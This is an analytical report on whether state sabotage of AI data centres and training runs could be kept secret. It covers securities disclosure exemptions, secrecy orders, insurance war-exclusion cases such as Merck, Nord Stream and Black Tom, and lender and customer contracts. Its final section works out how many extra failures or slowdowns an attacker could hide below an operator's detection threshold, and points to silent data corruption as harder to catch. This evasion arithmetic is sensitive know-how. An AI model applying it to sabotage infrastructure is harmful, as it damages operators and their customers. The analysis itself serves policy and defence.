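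The theft stayed secret even though the hackers knew about it. *Wired* later reported that AT&T had paid one of them about $370,000 in May to delete the data. From the end of May, newspapers also covered a wider series of thefts from customers of the cloud company Snowflake. AT&T was one of those customers, but the press did not name it for another six weeks. It helped that phone service continued as normal, so customers had no reason to ask what was wrong.

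### The exemption in section 13(b)(3)

Section 13(b)(3) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 lets the head of a federal agency, acting with the president's authority, release a company from certain duties when the company is cooperating on a matter of national security. The agency head must issue a specific written directive that sets out the facts, and the directive expires after a year unless renewed. Agencies must send the intelligence committees of Congress a yearly summary of the directives in force.

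President George W. Bush assigned the president's role to the Director of National Intelligence in a three-sentence memo, *Assignment of Function Relating to Granting of Authority* (White House, 2006). *Intelligence Czar Can Waive SEC Rules* (Kopecki, 2006) described this as broad authority to excuse listed companies from their usual accounting and disclosure obligations. The White House wouldn't say whether any president had ever used the power. John Coffee, a professor of securities law at Columbia University, suggested to Kopecki that a company might use it to hide spending on a secret plant abroad.

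The power is narrower than the article's headline suggests. The exemption covers only paragraph 2 of the same subsection, which requires companies to keep accurate books and adequate accounting controls. It doesn't cancel the duty to file a Form 8-K or the ban on lying to investors. If a directive allowed Oracle to keep $3 billion of burned chips on its books as if they still existed, the inaccurate ledger would not itself break paragraph 2. But the exemption would not protect Oracle from a fraud charge if it published accounts based on that ledger, or sold bonds to buyers who relied on those accounts.

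*Proposed Amendatory Language (S. 305)* (1977), an early draft of the exemption, shows that the drafters were concerned about companies that already worked on secret government projects and might have to reveal them to their accountants. The draft excused companies from more duties than the final law does, but only as far as was necessary to protect classified information. It also included a warning against using the exemption to hide illegal activity. Nothing in it suggests that anybody was thinking about concealing damage by a foreign attacker.

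### Classified information and classified contracts

A lesser-known rule in the Code of Federal Regulations, *Disclosure detrimental to the national defense or foreign policy*, dates from 1968 and requires companies to leave classified information out of anything they file with the SEC or a stock exchange. The code has a matching rule for prospectuses. Unlike the Attorney General's delay, these rules are compulsory and have no time limit of their own, so the information stays out for as long as it is classified, which can be decades.

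However, the government can classify only information that it owns, produces, commissions or controls. Oracle knows from its own engineers that 50,000 chips burned in a commercial building, so the government can't easily classify that fact. An intercepted telephone call showing which foreign officer ordered the fire belongs to the government. The rule is therefore far better at keeping secret who ordered an attack than at keeping secret that it happened. The company must also file a statement from the government that the missing material is classified or under review, and if that statement became public, investors would know there was something to look for.

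A company can accept wider secrecy in advance by signing a classified contract. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle run cloud services for secret government work. Employees with security clearances sign agreements that usually bind them for life, and they can go to prison for leaking. If a foreign state sabotaged machines reserved for this work, the operator would report it to the agency concerned and could tell others very little.

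But most frontier compute serves ordinary customers. Even where a classified cluster shares a campus with commercial ones, the classified cluster's contract doesn't bind the neighbours, the utility or the volunteer fire brigade.

Classified work can also make photography a crime. A federal law forbids unauthorised pictures of vital military installations and equipment, and a 1950 presidential order extended it to companies that develop or make classified equipment for the armed forces. In 2024 a court in Virginia jailed a Chinese student for six months for photographing naval ships at shipyards with a drone. It is doubtful that a judge would treat a data centre like a shipyard, and the law would do little about pictures already abroad.

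### Secrecy orders and the people they don't reach

American law also provides for several kinds of secrecy order, each covering something narrower than an attack. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government forbid an inventor to publish a patent application that could harm national security. Orders last a year and can be renewed, and several thousand are in force. One could cover a new method of sabotaging chips if someone tried to patent it, but not an event such as a fire, because the law applies only to inventions.

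Other orders stop companies from revealing that investigators have asked them for data. The FBI can use a national security letter to demand certain customer records, and the letter usually bans the company from mentioning the demand. If agents suspected that a saboteur had rented machines from Amazon, they could demand his account details and forbid Amazon from telling him. The ban often lasts for years, subject to review, but it covers only the demand, not any damage the saboteur did.

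Nuclear weapons are the exception. The Atomic Energy Act restricts information about their design even when private citizens work it out for themselves, which is why people call such information "born secret". Congress has passed no similar law for AI. A law that restricted information about the condition of large AI clusters would close many of the gaps described above, but it would have to bind every landlord, lender and electrician connected with the clusters.

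Journalists are the hardest people to silence. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post* from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. In 1979 a judge did bar a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work, but the government dropped the case after about six months because another publication had printed similar material. If the "born secret" rule, which classifies information about nuclear weapons from the moment it is created, could not sustain a ban for longer than that, a ban on reporting a damaged data centre would probably fail much sooner.

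American orders have even less force abroad. A bank in Frankfurt that loses its cloud service can tell anyone, and an American company's European subsidiary must comply with NIS2 even if the American government would prefer silence. The licence conditions that let the American government restrict American satellite operators do not apply to Chinese ones.

### The cryptography announcement of December 2026

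Companies often keep quiet simply because a government asks them to. In late 2026 two AI companies voluntarily cooperated to a great extent, though they were keeping a discovery secret rather than an attack.

Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI published a joint statement on 5 December. It said that "in recent months", while testing unreleased models, each company had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Both companies had promptly told the American government and had since consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. The weaknesses don't affect the newer American standards designed to withstand quantum computers, and the companies see no immediate threat to the public. They did not name the algorithms and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

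The public had learned of this in pieces. On Monday 30 November, Anthropic announced a different finding, a theoretical attack on two of the newer standards that outside cryptographers judged impractical. On Wednesday, the National Security Agency (NSA) called for an immediate speed-up in replacing older encryption because AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries that put existing systems at risk. *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* (Sabin, 2026) pointed out that the agency didn't identify the companies or the algorithms. The agency also didn't say whether the discoveries went beyond what was already public.

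People guessed at what was being kept secret. Rumours were already circulating that AI was about to solve P versus NP, a famous open problem with large implications for encryption. Bitcoin plunged and cybersecurity shares soared. By Saturday the companies and the administration were issuing coordinated statements to calm everyone down. "The world is not ending," an unnamed official told Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*. The joint statement was partly an attempt to undo the alarm, because the government found it hard to say nothing more once it had revealed that there was a secret.

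The companies kept the central secret for some time, perhaps months, and are still keeping the dangerous part of it. No known order compelled them to, but they had good reasons of their own, since publishing the methods would help criminals and both companies use the vulnerable encryption themselves. The government wanted part of the story made public because people are unlikely to replace working encryption without being told why.

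This cooperation would be harder to maintain after sabotage. In this case the companies had made the discovery themselves, could decide who had access to it and had no damage to explain. A sabotaged company might have lost billions of dollars, and might want the public to know that a foreign state, not its own engineers, was to blame.

### How much time the government can buy

If a listed cloud company detects an intruder on Monday 4 January 2027 and takes three weeks to decide that the incident is material, its Form 8-K is due on Friday 29 January. If the Attorney General grants every possible delay, the deadline moves to 29 May, nearly five months after the discovery. An SEC order could extend the secrecy beyond the six months by which Delaney's attacker hopes to set back a rival.

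Few companies would stay silent for the full period, because the delay applies only to Item 1.05. The company would still have to file its annual report around 1 March and its next quarterly report around 10 May, and it could hardly leave a loss of several billion dollars out of both. It would also have to avoid selling shares or bonds in the meantime. A theft of data, or damage too small to show in the accounts, could stay hidden for the full period. AT&T's 84 days are the best real guide to how long a company can stay silent, but they come from a single case in which nothing stopped working.

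An attack that starts a fire is harder to keep secret, partly because people can see the smoke and partly because of the disclosure rules. The Attorney General can delay filings under Item 1.05, but that item may not cover a bombing. The items that might apply, on destroyed assets and impairments, have no national security delay. The power to postpone disclosure is therefore weakest for the most violent attacks, which a government might most want to keep quiet.

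The government could do more to keep the cause secret. Suppose the FBI finds petrol residue in the ruins of a data hall. It can treat the residue as evidence in a criminal investigation and withhold the laboratory report, and the company can truthfully say that the authorities are still investigating. But the company would risk a fraud case if it blamed an electrical fault, knowing that to be false. Withholding the report might keep the arson out of the newspapers for months, if the local fire marshal also says nothing and the insurer is willing to wait that long to learn the cause.

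## Why insurers, lenders and customers need to know the cause

A fire that destroys a data hall causes a large financial loss, and who bears it often depends on the cause of the fire. Even an owner that would rather say nothing publicly has to give its insurers an explanation, and they will send their own engineers to check it. Most of this happens in private, but if the owner and its insurers disagree about the cause, one of them may try to prove in open court that a foreign state was responsible, regardless of what the governments involved would prefer.

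### Which policy pays

Large companies usually buy "all-risks" property insurance, which covers any physical damage that the policy doesn't expressly exclude. Nearly all such policies exclude war, and many also exclude terrorism, which insurers cover separately. Political violence insurance is broader than terrorism cover and can include war. The table shows roughly how these policies apply to one burned hall, though policy wording varies a lot.

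| Why the hall burned | Policy that would normally pay |
|---|---|
| Faulty battery | All-risks property |
| Arson by a criminal or former employee | All-risks property |
| Terrorism | Terrorism or political violence, if the owner bought it |
| Act of war | Political violence that includes war, if the owner bought it |
| Secret sabotage by a state in peacetime | Disputed |

An owner without war cover would prefer the cause to be a battery or an ordinary arsonist, while its property insurer would be better off if a government were responsible. The insurer also has good reason to pay for an investigation. On a $1 billion claim, a $10 million investigation pays for itself if it raises the insurer's chance of winning by more than one percentage point.

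The cause of a loss can also change how much insurers pay. The aircraft lessor AerCap lost jets stuck in Russia after the invasion of Ukraine and sought about $2 billion under an all-risks clause. London's High Court instead awarded it just over $1 billion from its war-risk insurers, according to Claims Journal's *War Risks Insurers Win Bid to Appeal UK Ruling* (2026). Those insurers won permission to appeal in March 2026.

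Governments sometimes have to take a position on the cause too. In the United States, a federal programme shares the cost of large terrorism losses, but only if the Treasury certifies the event as an act of terrorism. It never certified even the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing, so an administration could probably avoid the question if it wanted to.

### Merck and NotPetya

The owner starts a claim by notifying its insurers of the loss, which most policies require it to do promptly. The insurers appoint a loss adjuster and technical specialists, and the owner has to cooperate by opening the site and handing over records. While they investigate, insurers usually send a "reservation of rights" letter, which keeps their right to refuse the claim. If they refuse, the owner can sue, or go to arbitration if the policy requires it.

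The pharmaceutical company Merck experienced almost all of this after 27 June 2017, when malware called NotPetya reached it through an update to M.E.Doc, a Ukrainian accounting program. NotPetya looked like ransomware but left machines unusable. It infected about 10,000 of Merck's computers within 90 seconds and eventually more than 40,000, according to the 2023 decision of the New Jersey Superior Court, Appellate Division, in *Merck & Co., Inc. v. Ace American Insurance Company*. Zywave reports that Merck put its losses at more than $1.4 billion.

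Merck notified its insurers in July 2017 and received a reservation of rights letter. In February 2018 the American and British governments publicly blamed the Russian military. The next month most of the insurers sent a second letter, which for the first time cited an exclusion for "hostile or warlike action" by a government. Merck sued on 2 August, and on 20 August most of the insurers refused to pay. The insurers' consultant, Kroll, had concluded with high confidence that people working for Russia were very likely behind the attack.

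The insurers had therefore paid for their own attribution, and the lawsuit made it public. The attribution added little in this case because two governments had already accused Russia, but Kroll could have reached the same conclusion even if neither had.

Eight insurers were still contesting $699,475,000 of cover at the time of the appeal. The appeal court ruled for Merck on 1 May 2023. It held that the exclusion required military action and did not apply to an attack on a civilian supplier of accounting software, whether a government or a private actor had started the attack. Merck disputed that Russia was responsible, but neither court had to decide whether it was.

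New Jersey's Supreme Court agreed to hear the case. The parties settled on 3 January 2024, just before oral argument, according to Bloomberg Law's *Merck $1.4 Billion Cyberhack Settlement Ends ‘Warlike’ Act Claim* (2024). The terms are confidential, according to Insurance Journal's *Merck Settles Coverage Dispute With Insurers Over War Exclusion in NotPetya Attack* (2024). The food company Mondelez had settled a similar suit against Zurich in October 2022.

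### Nord Stream

On 26 September 2022, explosions ruptured three of the four Nord Stream gas pipelines between Russia and Germany. Nobody has claimed responsibility. Nord Stream AG, a Swiss company majority-owned by Russia's Gazprom, owned two of the ruptured lines. In 2024 it sued its insurers in London for about €580 million.

The insurers relied on an exclusion for damage "directly or indirectly occasioned by, happening through, or in consequence of war", and they had to prove that it applied. Nord Stream argued that they couldn't show a strong enough link to the war in Ukraine without knowing who had laid the explosives, according to Global Trade Review's *Nord Stream loses case against insurers after pipeline explosions*.

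The judge, Dame Clare Moulder, resolved this by considering each suspect in turn. Wikborg Rein's *Commercial Court upholds war exclusion in Nord Stream pipeline sabotage insurance claim* (2026) sets out her reasoning. Experts for both sides agreed that the only possible state perpetrators were Russia, the United States and Ukraine, including Ukrainians acting below government level. Ukraine's aim would have been to cut the revenue paying for Russia's invasion, Russia's to punish Germany for supporting Ukraine, and the United States' to threaten Russia with consequences if it kept fighting. The war was a significant cause in each case, so the insurers won on 6 July 2026 without anyone having to identify the attacker.

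The judge did consider who might have been responsible. The policy also excluded damage by or under the order of any government, and she considered whether this would apply if a small Ukrainian group had acted without its government. She concluded that, in that case, the head of Ukraine's armed forces had probably approved the operation. A private contract dispute had therefore put this conclusion in a public judgment. Kyiv denies any involvement.

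At trial, both sides' experts agreed that the attackers had used shaped charges, which direct a blast at one point. Nord Stream's pipeline expert suggested that a ship's anchor had dented one pipe, but the judge found that another explosion had caused the dent, citing a crater, pulverised concrete and a metal fragment with traces of explosive.

Governments could delay this work but not stop it. Sweden and Denmark closed off the sites, so Nord Stream's own inspections began only after 33 days in the Swedish sector and 47 in the Danish, according to *Nord Stream AG v Lloyd's Insurance Company S.A* (Moulder, 2026). Neither country has released the findings of its own surveys. American police could likewise seal a burned data hall, and the owner and its insurers would have to wait to inspect it.

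An attack on Abilene in peacetime would be harder for insurers, because they could not attribute the damage to a war. Under the same policy wording, they would have to prove that a government did it, though not necessarily which one. That was fairly easy for the Nord Stream pipelines on the seabed, because every serious suspect was a state or had a state's help. A fire in Texas could have been set by an extortionist or a local opponent of data centres, and the insurers would have to rule out such suspects. Insurers might therefore have more reason to find out who carried out peacetime sabotage than they had after Nord Stream.

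Nord Stream AG may appeal. Wikborg Rein wrote on 14 July that an appeal would not be surprising, given the sums involved and the new legal questions. German prosecutors charged a Ukrainian man the same month with taking part in the attack.

### Black Tom

Private claimants spent even longer trying to prove who had blown up Black Tom, a railway pier in Jersey City, New Jersey. On 30 July 1916, munitions stored there exploded, killing at least four people, causing about $20 million of damage and breaking windows across Manhattan. The United States was still neutral in the First World War, and the munitions were bound for Germany's enemies.

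Nobody could hide the explosion, but its cause was unclear. People first suspected smoky fires that guards had lit to keep mosquitoes away. The Lehigh Valley Railroad, which owned the pier, had a financial reason to prefer another explanation, because customers who had lost goods blamed it for storing them carelessly. The Russian government sued it over lost munitions and won.

In 1922 the United States and Germany set up a commission to decide American claims from the war. The railroad and a group of insurance underwriters brought claims, as did a munitions company whose plant at Kingsland, New Jersey, had burned down in January 1917. The commission rejected their claims in 1930. It accepted that Germany had authorised sabotage in America, but not that German agents had caused these two disasters.

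The claimants kept looking for evidence and produced a coded message, written in lemon juice across the pages of a magazine, that seemed to tie German agents to both attacks. The commission rejected it in 1932. The claimants' lawyers then gathered evidence that German witnesses had lied, and the commission reopened the case. The German commissioner withdrew in March 1939. That June the remaining members found Germany responsible, and in October they awarded the claimants about $50 million with interest.

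By then 23 years had passed, and the two countries had fought a war and made peace. The finding also depended on Germany's defeat, because the commission would not have existed without it.

Owners today can also sue a foreign state under American law for some wrongs committed on American soil. In 1980 a court held Chile liable for a car bomb that had killed the exiled diplomat Orlando Letelier in Washington. Suits over hacking from abroad can fail, however. In 2017 a federal appeals court threw out a suit against Ethiopia over spyware because part of the wrong had taken place outside the United States. An insurer that pays a claim can usually take over the owner's right to sue whoever caused the damage, so even an insurer that has paid in full may want to know who burned down a data centre.

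### How Lloyd's clauses deal with state hackers

Insurers changed their policy wording before the Merck case ended. Lloyd's of London, a marketplace where groups of insurers share large risks, set new requirements for every standalone cyber policy starting on or after 31 March 2023. These policies must exclude losses from war and from state-backed attacks that significantly impair a state's ability to function or its security, according to Browne Jacobson's *State backed cyber attacks*. Lloyd's updated the requirements in May 2024 (Turk, 2024, *State backed cyber attack wordings*).

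Insurers can choose among several model clauses from a trade body, the Lloyd's Market Association. The strictest, *War and Cyber Operation Exclusion No. 1* (Lloyd's Market Association, 2025), excludes every "cyber operation", which broadly means hacking by or for a state. If an owner's policy had this clause and hackers ruined a training run, the claim would depend on whether the hackers worked for a government.

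A milder clause, Lloyd's Market Association's *LMA5567A* (2025), excludes a cyber operation only if it is part of a war or the preparation for one, or if it makes a country an "impacted state", which roughly means that it has badly damaged the country's essential services or national defence. Spoiling one developer's model would be very unlikely to do that to the United States. Outside a war, the insurer would have no reason to dispute who carried out the attack, because it would have to pay the claim whoever was responsible.

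The clauses also differ on how to attribute an attack. Under Lloyd's Market Association's *War, Cyber War and Cyber Operation Exclusion No. 4* (2025), the main factor is whether the government of the country where the affected computers are located blames another state. Until that government decides, the insurer may rely on a reasonable inference. Other versions give official attribution less weight and have the insurer and policyholder consider whatever reasonable evidence they have, which may include a government's statement. Jenner & Block's *The State of the Insurance Market for Cyber Incidents* notes that some versions omit the attribution paragraph.

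Munich Re's *War and Cyber Operation Exclusion* (2023) requires the insurer to prove attribution with other evidence if a government takes too long to attribute an attack, can't attribute it or doesn't.

The US government therefore couldn't stop a dispute by refusing to name a culprit, but it could make the insurer's case much weaker. If the best evidence is an intercepted phone call that the National Security Agency won't release, the insurer can't meet its burden of proof and has to pay the claim. Once paid, the owner has no reason to pursue the matter, and the attacker's identity stays secret.

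### War cover after the Gulf strikes

The Iranian strikes of March 2026 raised the question of who decides what counts as war. Global Reinsurance reported that Dubai's main airport and the Fairmont The Palm hotel had bought terrorism cover but not the broader kind that includes war. Its sources didn't know whether Gulf governments would call the attacks terrorism or war, or whose definition would apply to policies written under local law and reinsured in London. One expected the local authorities to "want to support business". If so, the official description of an attack might depend partly on which insurance businesses had bought.

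War insurance became scarce within weeks. Joe Peiser, an executive at the insurance broker Aon, said in *The cost of ‘war insurance’ in the Gulf has risen 1,900%* (Hoffman, 2026) that the annual price of $100 million of cover against war and terrorism had risen from $250,000 to $5 million. Before the war, a developer could buy up to $3 billion of cover for a single data centre in the region. By early April, Aon could probably arrange no more than $100 million, about 1% of the estimated cost of Google's Omaha site.

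One broker gave these figures in the middle of a war, and prices may have fallen since. But in June the law firm Browne Jacobson still warned of heavy claims, in *Middle East conflict could become costliest political violence loss on record* (2026).

It is unclear how much Amazon recovered. Moneywise's *Amazon lost $150 million when drones hit its gulf-state data centers* reports that insurance didn't cover the damage. Its evidence is a general remark by Tom Harper, a data centre specialist at the broker Gallagher, that policies typically exclude war. Amazon may have bought separate war cover.

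Scarce insurance cover could make some attacks easier to hide. An owner that knows a state was responsible, and that its policies exclude state attacks, may not bother to claim, so no insurer will investigate. Claims may also understate the damage for political reasons. Bilal Bassiouni of the consultancy Pangea-Risk told Dyson (2026) that Gulf states might under-report damage to protect their reputation for safety.

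### Lenders and customers

Data centres took on more than $178 billion in credit deals in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Confront Rising Cyber and Physical Security Threats* (2026). A loan agreement normally requires the borrower to tell its lenders promptly about a default, a large loss of property or anything else likely to seriously harm the business. If the chips or the building are collateral, the lenders usually have first claim on the insurance money.

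Lenders care about the cause because it can determine whether insurance covers their collateral. If a battery destroyed $3 billion of chips, the insurer pays and the lenders are fairly safe. If a foreign state did it and the policy excludes such attacks, the lenders lose their collateral and insurance doesn't replace it. They might demand early repayment, and the borrower would have to raise new money from investors it can't lie to. Lenders normally sign confidentiality agreements, so notifying them doesn't make the news public. But a large loan may have dozens of lenders, and some will want to sell their share when they hear the news.

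Ordinary cloud customers have much less need to know the cause. Their contracts provide service credits, which are discounts on future bills when a service is down for too long. Under Amazon's standard terms for rented servers, the credit rises to the full monthly charge if the service is available less than 95% of the time, or down for more than 36 hours in a 30-day month. To claim the credit, the customer only has to show that the service was down.

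The supplier has to discuss the cause only if it tries to avoid paying by claiming force majeure, meaning that the event was beyond its control. Most contracts allow this defence, and Amazon could presumably have used it in the Gulf. Instead, Amazon gave customers credits worth about $150 million, according to Moneywise, which cites *Forbes*. A supplier that wanted to keep the cause secret could also pay, and for Amazon that would cost less than one day's profit.

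Credits may not be enough for customers who have permanently lost data. *Amazon's AWS Facilities in Bahrain, UAE Still Not Restored From Iran War* (Dalatey, 2026) reports that Amazon told customers in September that it could not restore its Bahrain facility, or data held only in one of its three UAE zones. Amazon also said the damage had exceeded what its services were designed to withstand. A bank that has lost its records will want to know whether that is true or whether Amazon designed the services badly.

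The stakes are higher when a developer has rented a whole campus. If Oracle could not deliver the computing power it had promised OpenAI, it might owe billions unless it could show that the failure was beyond its control. Sabotage would support that defence better than faulty wiring would. But Oracle might also be claiming on a property policy that excludes acts of governments, so it would benefit most if the saboteur had no links to a foreign government. OpenAI and the insurer would each have a reason to check Oracle's account, and OpenAI might have to pass Oracle's notice on to its own customers to explain its delays.

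### Claims that never reach the public

Very large owners may not need an outside insurer. Merck had to bear the first $150 million of a loss before its policies paid anything, and it owned a "captive", an insurance company that exists to insure its parent. Amazon is rich enough to bear the loss of a data hall without insurance. If it chose to do that, nobody outside the company would have to examine the wreckage before Amazon replaced the hall. But smaller owners such as CoreWeave have lenders who insist on insurance.

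Insurance disputes can also stay private. Many big American companies buy part of their insurance in Bermuda, on a standard form that requires disputes to go to confidential arbitration in London. Arbitrators could hear evidence that a foreign intelligence service had burned down a data centre, and the public might never learn that the hearing took place. Even in open court, the parties can settle before a judge rules. Merck sued more than twenty insurers and reinsurers, and many settled before the appeal.

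Courts are also slow. Merck waited almost six years from the attack to the appeal ruling, and Nord Stream AG waited three years and nine months for its judgment. A president deciding whether to retaliate would have days or weeks. The insurers' private investigation is much faster, but Merck's insurers still took about nine months to raise the exclusion and nearly fourteen to refuse the claim. An attacker that needs to keep its role secret for only six months is unlikely to be exposed by a court ruling in that time. The greater risk is that an adjuster, lawyer or reinsurer working on the claim talks to a reporter.

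## Sabotage that looks like ordinary malfunction

An insurer investigates a loss only after the owner files a claim, and an owner that blames routine hardware trouble has nothing to claim for. Regulators and reporters also investigate only after someone suspects something. If even the victim mistakes sabotage for a malfunction, as happened for a time with Stuxnet, the attack could stay secret indefinitely.

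The covert operations against training runs that Hendrycks and colleagues include in MAIM have the best chance of staying secret if they look like ordinary malfunctions. Large clusters break down often, so a few more breakdowns might pass as bad luck.

### How often large clusters break down

Training a large model usually means running one job on thousands of chips, which exchange results every few seconds. If one chip fails, the others normally have to stop, reload the last saved copy of the model (a checkpoint) and resume from there.

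Meta's 2024 report on its Llama 3 model counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on 16,384 chips, or nearly eight a day. Meta has since trained on much larger clusters. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma et al., 2026) reports 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day for a job on about 32,000 chips, or about nine a day with eight chips to a server. The paper estimates that a job on 100,000 chips would have a failure every 18 minutes, or 80 a day. A conventional restart at that size takes up to 10 minutes, so the cluster would do useful work only 44% of the time. The paper's method raises this to 80% by letting unaffected parts of the cluster keep running.

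Other operators report quite different failure rates. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu et al., 2025) describes a three-month job on 9,600 chips with about 155 failures, excluding planned restarts. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) reports 17 failures in 55 days on 504 chips. The table puts all the rates on the same scale, assuming eight chips per server.

| Source | Chips | Interruptions a day | Per 1,000 servers a day |
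|---|---|---|---|
| *From Detection to Recovery* | 504 | 0.3 | 4.9 |
| Wan and colleagues | 9,600 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| Meta's Llama 3 report | 16,384 | 7.8 | 3.8 |
| Salpekar and colleagues, smaller job | 32,000 | 9 | 2.3 |
| Salpekar and colleagues, larger cluster | 100,000 | 80 | 6.4 |

The rates differ by a factor of more than four, partly because companies count different things. Even within Meta, the larger cluster fails almost three times as often as its size alone would predict. It spans several buildings and needs more network equipment, which may explain some of the difference. Large clusters also fail often because they have so many parts. *MCCL* (2026) cites an estimate that if each network link in a 100,000-chip cluster lasted five years on average, the first would still fail within half an hour.

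### How long an owner needs to notice extra failures

Suppose a cluster normally has λ interruptions a day and something adds δ more. Over *T* days the owner expects λ*T* interruptions. If they are independent of one another, chance alone makes the count vary with a standard deviation of √(λ*T*). The extra failures add δ*T*. A common threshold for taking an excess seriously is three standard deviations, which it reaches when

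δ*T* = 3√(λ*T*), so *T* = 9λ/δ²

The table gives the results for a cluster like Llama 3's and for one with 100,000 chips.

| Rise in failures | Normally 8 a day | Normally 80 a day |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 450 days | 45 days |
| 10% | 112 days | 11 days |
| 50% | 4.5 days | 11 hours |
| 100% | about a day | under 3 hours |

Frequent failures provide less cover for sabotage than they might seem to. If sabotage raises the failure rate by a given percentage, the operator of a cluster with ten times as many failures can detect the increase ten times sooner, because more failures give a reliable estimate of the rate in less time.

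These times are somewhat optimistic. When the expected excess reaches three standard deviations, the actual count still has an even chance of falling below the threshold. To be about 98% sure of catching a 10% rise on the smaller cluster, the owner would need 312 days. The formula also assumes the owner already knows the normal rate, λ. If the owner has to estimate it from an earlier period of equal length, the 112 days become about 225.

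Failures are also not fully independent. Wan and colleagues found that failures typically affect one machine at a time, but at Meta, 37 interruptions from numerical errors came from seven servers. If failures arrive in batches of *k*, detection takes *k* times as long. Meta's numerical errors came in batches of about five, but they were only 5.5% of all interruptions. Assuming the rest were independent, the detection time rises modestly, from 112 days to about 139.

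An unstable baseline does far more damage to the method. The *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025) reports that engineers cut the daily rate of hardware failures from 2% to 0.1%. At Meta, faulty chip computation fell from the main cause of interruptions to the fourth, while failures of devices on the servers' internal connections rose from negligible to 18%. New hardware is worse, since *SIGMA* (2025) found that its kinds of failure keep changing. ByteDance's cluster failed more often late in long runs, and its engineers interrupted jobs 9,582 times in three months to change code or data, each time risking new faults. If the normal failure rate drifts by 20% for innocent reasons, an owner that looks only at the total can go years without being able to tell whether a 10% rise is due to sabotage.

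Owners have much more data than the total. They can compare servers over the same days, which removes any drift that affects the whole cluster. They also sort failures by type. Of the 678 interruptions that Salpekar and colleagues classified, only seven had an unknown cause and only two came from the cooling system. They represent about 74 days at the reported rate, so three cooling failures in a given week would happen by chance about one time in a thousand. To test a diagnostic tool, Meta's engineers planted about 1,500 faults in dozens of training jobs. The tool identified the right server 97.8% of the time.

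Software can find a faulty server without establishing why it failed. A component damaged on purpose may look much like one with a manufacturing defect.

### The less visible the harm, the less it achieves

The same arithmetic gives a limit on the damage an attacker can hide among ordinary interruptions. Over *T* days, fewer than 3√(λ*T*) extra failures would stay below three standard deviations. In a 100-day run that normally has 80 failures a day, that is about 268 extra failures, a rise of a little over 3%. If each one stops the run for ten minutes, the run loses about 45 hours. Meta's newer recovery method cuts the delay to three minutes, which would reduce the loss to about 13 hours.

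Delaney's attacker wants to delay a rival by at least six months, which would take about 26,000 ten-minute stops, nearly a hundred times as many. The attacker can hide more sabotage if the baseline drifts. If the owner would accept a 20% rise as normal drift, the loss over 100 days grows to 11 days, still a small fraction of six months.

Slowdowns are harder to detect than stops, because a component can keep working at reduced speed. But owners watch the speed of a run closely. ByteDance's engineers recorded 442 declines in the share of the chips' theoretical capacity that its jobs were using. Normal speed also changes during a run, which makes a slowdown harder to recognize. Software tuning during the two jobs that Wan and colleagues describe made them 25% and 58% more efficient. A 10% slowdown could perhaps pass as disappointing tuning, and over 100 days it would set a run back by roughly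 ten days.

The trade-off is weakest for errors that neither stop nor slow the run. A defective chip can return wrong answers without an error message, which engineers call silent data corruption. According to *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026), such errors get past the error-correcting codes that protect a computer's memory. They happen naturally. *TrainSDC* (2026) cites a 2023 estimate by Google's Gemini team that they could affect training every one to two weeks. At ByteDance, Nvidia's diagnostic software detected only 70% of cases.

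Training tolerates many small errors, which makes them hard to notice but also keeps most of them from doing much harm. However, *TrainSDC* found that the size of the immediate disturbance is a poor guide to the eventual harm. Some errors fade as training continues, but others bias later steps and leave lasting damage, so the trade-off doesn't always hold here. The 45-hour limit doesn't apply to this kind of harm, and nobody has published an equivalent limit for it.

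Developers do have defences. They test the model during training, and they can recompute a suspicious step or return to an earlier checkpoint. Meta's engineers traced one silent error to 32 numbers out of the 2 trillion that made up the model, but other errors may go unnoticed. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025), the first detailed study of real cases, used machines that routine checks had already flagged as unhealthy. Because the sample excluded faulty machines that passed those checks, the study can't establish how much damage goes undetected.

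Checkpoints also make much of the damage reversible, since a developer that finds a problem loses only the work done after the last clean copy. Lohn (2025) notes in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* that many analysts consider the effects of past cyberattacks in general small and reversible, but adds that this view may understate the attacks' value for spying. An attacker that wants to learn what a rival is building has much less need to cause visible harm than one that wants to stop that work.

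### Why owners investigate, and why the answer stays private

At an assumed $3 per chip-hour, a 100,000-chip cluster costs $300,000 an hour, so 80 ten-minute stops would waste about $4 million a day. Meta redesigned its training software to recover time lost to such stops, without considering sabotage.

Repairing broken parts also involves other companies. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites hardware failure rates of 2% to 5% a month at IBM, with many repairs requiring the vendor. To get a replacement under warranty, an owner normally has to return the part or describe the fault, and the supplier has a reason to check because it doesn't want to pay for damage it isn't responsible for. A supplier that sees returns from many customers may notice that one site is sending back unusually many failed parts, though it will probably suspect a bad batch or poor-quality power before sabotage by a foreign government.

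Operators often stop looking for the cause of a failure early, because their aim is to get the job running. ByteDance's policy is to remove suspect machines first and find the exact fault later, so it may remove a group of eight when only one or two are faulty. Across 19 large jobs, retrying fixed 22.7% of failures, which the system attributed to temporary faults. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a training job in which software resolved 89 of 99 recorded failures without human help.

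Engineers do investigate faults that are hard to diagnose. ByteDance's engineers needed several days of testing to find defective chips in two machines that kept stalling. At Meta, investigations of numerical errors took between several hours and several days. An engineer who spends that long on a fault may well find signs of tampering, if there are any.

When a developer rents its cluster, two companies may each hold part of the evidence. Most of the node failures in the Beam report came from power faults, which the compute provider promptly fixed. The developer has the record of which jobs failed, while the provider's technicians see the electrical equipment. Each company could explain its own part of an incident that would look strange if someone combined the evidence.

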